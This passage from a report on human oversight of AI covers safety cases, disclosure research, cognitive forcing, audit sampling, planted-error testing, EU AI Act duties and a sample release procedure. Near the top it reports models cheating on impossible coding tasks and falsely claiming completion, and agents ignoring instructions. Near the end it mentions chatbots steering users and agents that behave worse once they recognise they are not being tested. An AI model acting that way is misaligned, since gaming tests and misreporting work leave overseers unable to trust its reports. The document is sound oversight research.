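Bowkis and colleagues raise further concerns. Agents may make mistakes that reviewers do not expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model may share blind spots. Agents can also produce research faster than people can review it, and their arguments may eventually become too unfamiliar for people to follow. A developer could ask an agent to select the few most important papers, but would then have to trust its selection. In most fields, later results expose such mistakes, but in safety research those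 results might come too late.

This is a forecast, supported by examples of weaker failures. The paper cites developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of cases. But it acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and that human research also contains undetected errors. It is not yet known whether AI-written research would contain more undetected errors than human research after review.

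*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how experts judge such research today. It describes a method called shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper and does its own research on it, which the paper's authors then grade. The team did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and their authors rejected both of the agents' results. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day and ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on the length of the paper.

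This is somewhat reassuring, because the experts did not mistake finished-looking papers for good research. But there were only two cases, and the judges were unusually well prepared because they had already worked on the same questions. They may also have been stricter with research that competed with their own. A release committee would usually be judging answers that nobody on it had worked out independently. The study therefore shows that current agents can fail to convince the best-informed readers, but they may still convince less informed ones. A direct test, of the kind Bowkis and colleagues propose, would be to plant known errors in a collection of research papers and measure how many a separate group of reviewers found.

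### Lessons from an aircraft and from small print

Other industries have long used safety cases. In 2006 a Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the dangerous design and prevented the loss.

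Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. He criticised safety cases in general as too long, obscurely written and focused on compliance more than actual risk. He wanted to keep them, but in a shorter form that the people operating the equipment could understand and help to write.

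An inquiry into a crash examines a safety case that failed, so it can't show how often others succeed. It does identify a cause of failure, the expectation that the conclusion will be "safe", which shorter documents alone would not remove. A 20-page argument can be as careless as a 300-page one if everyone expects that conclusion. Barrett and colleagues' adversarial approach is one way to counter that expectation.

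Research on consumer law gives a more pessimistic comparison. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), and later in a book, that laws requiring companies to inform the public usually fail. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them well, and people must then read, understand and use them. One disclosure may be too long to absorb, and even short ones accumulate until nobody can keep up. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted that simpler wording would solve the problem, because people would still face too many demands on their attention. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement.

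Critics reply that disclosures differ too much for a general verdict. In a 2015 review of the book, the legal scholar Ryan Bubb argued that some designs work better than others and that researchers should find out which. Restaurant hygiene grades became a favourite example of success after Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that people in Los Angeles suffered less food poisoning once restaurants had to display a letter grade. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the case with better data and found that this result did not hold up, so even a simple letter grade may do less than its supporters hoped.

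Another reply is that a disclosure can work even if most of the public never reads it, as long as a few experts do and others act on what they find. This argument fits system cards better than software licences, because regulators, business customers and researchers have strong reasons to read system cards. Simula and thezvi already do some of this work. However, they have to start again with each new card, and for many of the most important results they can report the developer's claims but cannot test them.

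## How oversight can be designed around limited attention

An employer can rarely give overseers time to read everything, but it can decide what they see first, which cases they check closely, and how to find out what they miss. Experiments with AI advice support some of these choices, while others are based on arithmetic or on experience in fields such as airport security.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

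An overseer who has already formed a view will notice when the AI's answer differs from her own, which gives her a reason to look again. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for any step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors and pilots have long used such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs, in which people answered before they saw an AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggestions. The table shows how often the 199 participants picked the right ingredient.

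| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Explained advice | 56% | 8% |
| Explained advice with forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. It did not change overall accuracy, apparently because people also made less use of correct advice. Based on the rounded figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 72 per cent of the time with ordinary advice and 67 per cent with forcing. If people always behaved this way, forcing would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 79 per cent of the time. An employer who mainly wants overseers to catch errors might still choose forcing.

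The three versions did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 200 cases would take 100 minutes of the day. People liked the forcing versions less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from them.

Later tests have been less encouraging:

- Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. People who had to identify a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging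 a draft correctly.
- *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people whose chatbot tried to steer them, for example towards a worse hotel. A warning at the right moment cut the share of steered choices from 72 to 54 per cent. Making people write a response to the warning added no detectable benefit, though groups of 30 were too small to reveal a modest one.
- In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), writing an answer first did not protect people from the AI's false statements. They also relied on the AI more in tasks without this step, perhaps to save effort.

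In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. People then relied less on incorrect suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, so the result may not carry over to answers that are harder to check.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice probably helps most when the overseer can do the task herself. People without AI help found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so their own judgements were often worth protecting from its mistakes. An overseer who could only guess has little to gain. Experts may also hold on to their first view too firmly. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice,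 even when the AI was more accurate.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), an earlier paper by Le's co-author Tim Miller, proposes removing the recommendation altogether. The AI may help rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which hypothesis to examine and then sees the evidence for and against it. She has no AI recommendation to anchor on, and she sees objections to the answer she favours.

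Le and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. Lay people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as its age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without a prediction. The weight of a feature x as evidence for a hypothesis h was

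log [P(x|h) ÷ P(x|not h)].

If a feature is four times as common among expensive houses as among others, its weight for "high price" is log 4, which is positive. If it is a quarter as common, the weight is equally large but negative.

People who saw the evidence for all three price ranges made better decisions and over-relied on the AI less than those who saw a recommendation, but they were slightly more likely to disagree with the AI when it was right. The improvement in decisions fits the result from fact-checking, in which quotations without a verdict helped people most.

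The proposal still needs an independent test, because Miller worked on this one. The AI's prediction was also only partly hidden. The three price ranges were equally common in the data, so anyone who added up the weights could work out which range the AI predicted. Participants paid more attention to the displayed evidence than to their own knowledge, which would be a weakness if the AI's evidence were wrong. They also had 18 weights to consider instead of six, and a release committee with dozens of possible failures would have far more.

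### Choosing which cases to check

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two sets of 41 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study was about the participants' experience, so it doesn't show which strategy would catch the most errors.

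If an overseer checks the cases she considers riskiest, also checking a random sample of the rest can reveal errors where she didn't expect them. She can also use the sample to estimate how many errors could remain among the cases nobody checks.

Suppose an AI has approved 10,000 insurance claims, and an auditor checks 300 of them at random without finding an error. If a share r of the approvals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1 per cent, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 100 of the 10,000 approvals are wrong. For a sample of n cases with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n.

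This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 80 per cent of them, the limit rises to about 1.2 per cent. If she recognises every error and finds two, the limit is about 2.1 per cent.

The number of cases in a random sample matters much more than the share of all cases it covers. Checking 3 per cent of 1,000 claims means checking only 30, and even if those 30 contained no errors, the overall error rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. Random samples also protect poorly against rare disasters. Showing that fewer than one case in 10,000 is harmful would take a sample of about 30,000 with no harmful cases, so dangerous actions need separate controls, such as blocking them by default.

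The auditor should draw the sample after the AI has finished its work, so that neither the AI nor its developer can prepare the chosen cases for review. The sample should include cases in which the AI was confident, because people who review only the uncertain ones will miss the AI's confident errors.

### Making documents and judgements easier to check

A layered document starts with a short core that lists each claim, the evidence for it and any known weaknesses, with links to the full results. A reader can follow the links that matter to her decision. Nobody appears to have tested this on people deciding whether to release an AI model. But Aleecia McDonald and colleagues tested layered privacy policies on 749 internet users in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009). People answered questions faster with layered policies than with ordinary ones, but less accurately.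 Readers may treat the short layer as the whole document. A committee could counter this by assigning each important claim to a named person, who must trace it to the original evidence.

Splitting a judgement into parts can also make it easier to check. Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) built two data analysis tools that divided the AI's work into steps or phases with assumptions the user could edit. The 18 people who tried them found the results easier to verify than with an ordinary chatbot, although this was their opinion and not a count of errors found. The division can be wrong, as it was when raters answered every part of a question about deception without considering whether the AI was deceptive. Someone therefore has to check that the parts cover the original question before anyone answers them.

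### Measuring the overseer

An employer can plant errors and count how many an overseer catches. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards whether she missed a planted image, so the procedure both tests and trains her. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results over time and using a large, representative set of images, because a few planted weapons are weak evidence of one person's performance.

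Planted errors are especially useful when real ones are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single batch, knowing that cancer was common among them, they missed only 12 per cent.

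The theory of rational inattention similarly predicts that overseers will catch a smaller share of errors as an AI improves. The size of the effect could differ between searching an image and reading an agent's log. Even so, a test in which half of the cases are faulty would probably overestimate how well overseers do at work, where errors are rarer. Wolfe and colleagues found a partial remedy in 2007, when short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

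An employer can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose an overseer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80 per cent, and also finds 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 15, and she missed about three. That assumption is the weak point, because an employer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. Planting errors also takes up reviewing time, and the employer must remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

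### Workload, training and independence

A display can't help an overseer who has too little time to read it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from patent examiners. Naito cites research in which examiners had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito proposes capping the work that enters review. Simple counts, such as the number of pages, claims and citations in a patent application, would be used to estimate how long each item takes to review. Once the estimated work reached the reviewers' capacity, further items would wait. In Naito's simulations, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers or improving their tools. However, these results depend on assumed growth rates, and in most runs the cap lost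 its advantage if its effect faded within about six years. A cap also delays good submissions along with bad ones, and a short item can be harder to judge than a long one. A cap is easier to apply when an employer's own agents produce the work, because the employer can limit how many changes they submit each day.

Training has had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on classifying images of fictitious tissue samples, in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common errors of judgement made fewer mistakes on written cases. It also covers a study in which similar training did not reduce medical students' errors. Practice on the actual task, with feedback on planted errors, seems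 more useful than a general lesson about bias.

Whoever wrote the material should not also summarise it, because the summary can leave out the same faults. Even a separate copy of the same model may share its blind spots, as METR's investigators found. The best experimental support for independence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

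The experiment changed all of these arrangements together, so it can't show how much independence contributed on its own. Independence also takes time and money, because an outsider needs access to the original records and has to learn how the system works.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

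- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

For most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They can still make the same mistake if they both see the same persuasive display.

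Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to a legal summary in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Act gives few details about technical design, so the provider has to work out suitable measures. People who use AI privately have no duty to oversee it.

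These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, organisations can find guidance in the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, which warns that many common assumptions about overseers are too optimistic.

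Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform much of the oversight these policies require. Such policies may make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

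The emphasis on awareness is open to the same criticism. *AI Watchdog* found that timely warnings changed people's choices but did not significantly change how aware they said they were of manipulation. Fact-checkers also over-relied on AI verdicts even when these came with a warning. An organisation could teach its staff about automation bias and record their attendance, but they could still catch few errors.

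Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so it does not have to work this way. Green suggests requiring public bodies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Results from planted errors could provide that evidence.

### A sample procedure for one release decision

Article 14 concerns high-risk systems in use, so it does not prescribe how a developer should decide whether to release a new model. The following procedure is for a hypothetical coding agent that can edit a customer's files and run commands. The developer has records of 10,000 test runs, each of which takes six minutes to read. Five reviewers have 12 hours each, 60 in total.

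| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. The committee sets its conditions before reading the results: it will refuse release unless it can be reasonably confident that serious faults occur in fewer than 2 per cent of runs. | Theory about how defaults affect disclosure; analogy with diagnosis, where forming hypotheses first seems to help |
| 2. The developer supplies a 20-page core that covers a fixed list of tests, with links to the raw results. Each reviewer traces some of the claims. | Theory about missing information; analogy with privacy policies, where readers of the short version were less accurate |
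| 3. An outside team with access to the raw records writes the case against release. | Analogy with pollution audits; case studies of AI investigations |
| 4. Reviewers check 300 random runs and the 50 that look riskiest, without seeing the developer's verdict on them. | Arithmetic for the random sample; experimental evidence, from crowd workers, for hiding the verdict |
| 5. An outsider mixes in 30 runs with known serious faults and counts how many the reviewers catch. | Analogy with airport and cancer screening |
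| 6. Each reviewer records a verdict before any discussion. The developer may then reply once, and the reviewers vote. | Limited experimental evidence on independent votes; analogy with debates for the reply |
| 7. If the vote favours release, a small group of customers gets the agent first, with dangerous commands blocked by default. | Evidence that users approve dangerous commands; judgement about how large the group should be |

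The five reviewers need 38 hours in total to read the 380 runs and about two hours to read the core. That leaves 20 hours for tracing claims, reading the case against release and voting. If the runs were too long to read in full, an AI would have to select passages, and the sample would bound the error rate less reliably.

Suppose the reviewers find no serious fault in the random sample and catch 24 of the 30 planted ones. Their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 61 per cent, so the committee uses that figure. The upper limit on the rate of serious faults is then about 1.6 per cent, which meets the condition. Finding one serious fault in the random sample would raise the limit to about 2.6 per cent, and the committee would refuse release.

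Even if the reviewers find no problems in the sample, they have only checked how the agent behaves in tests. An agent that recognises a test could behave worse with real customers, so the procedure starts with a small group of them. The reviewers should repeat steps 4 and 5 on records of real use before that group grows.
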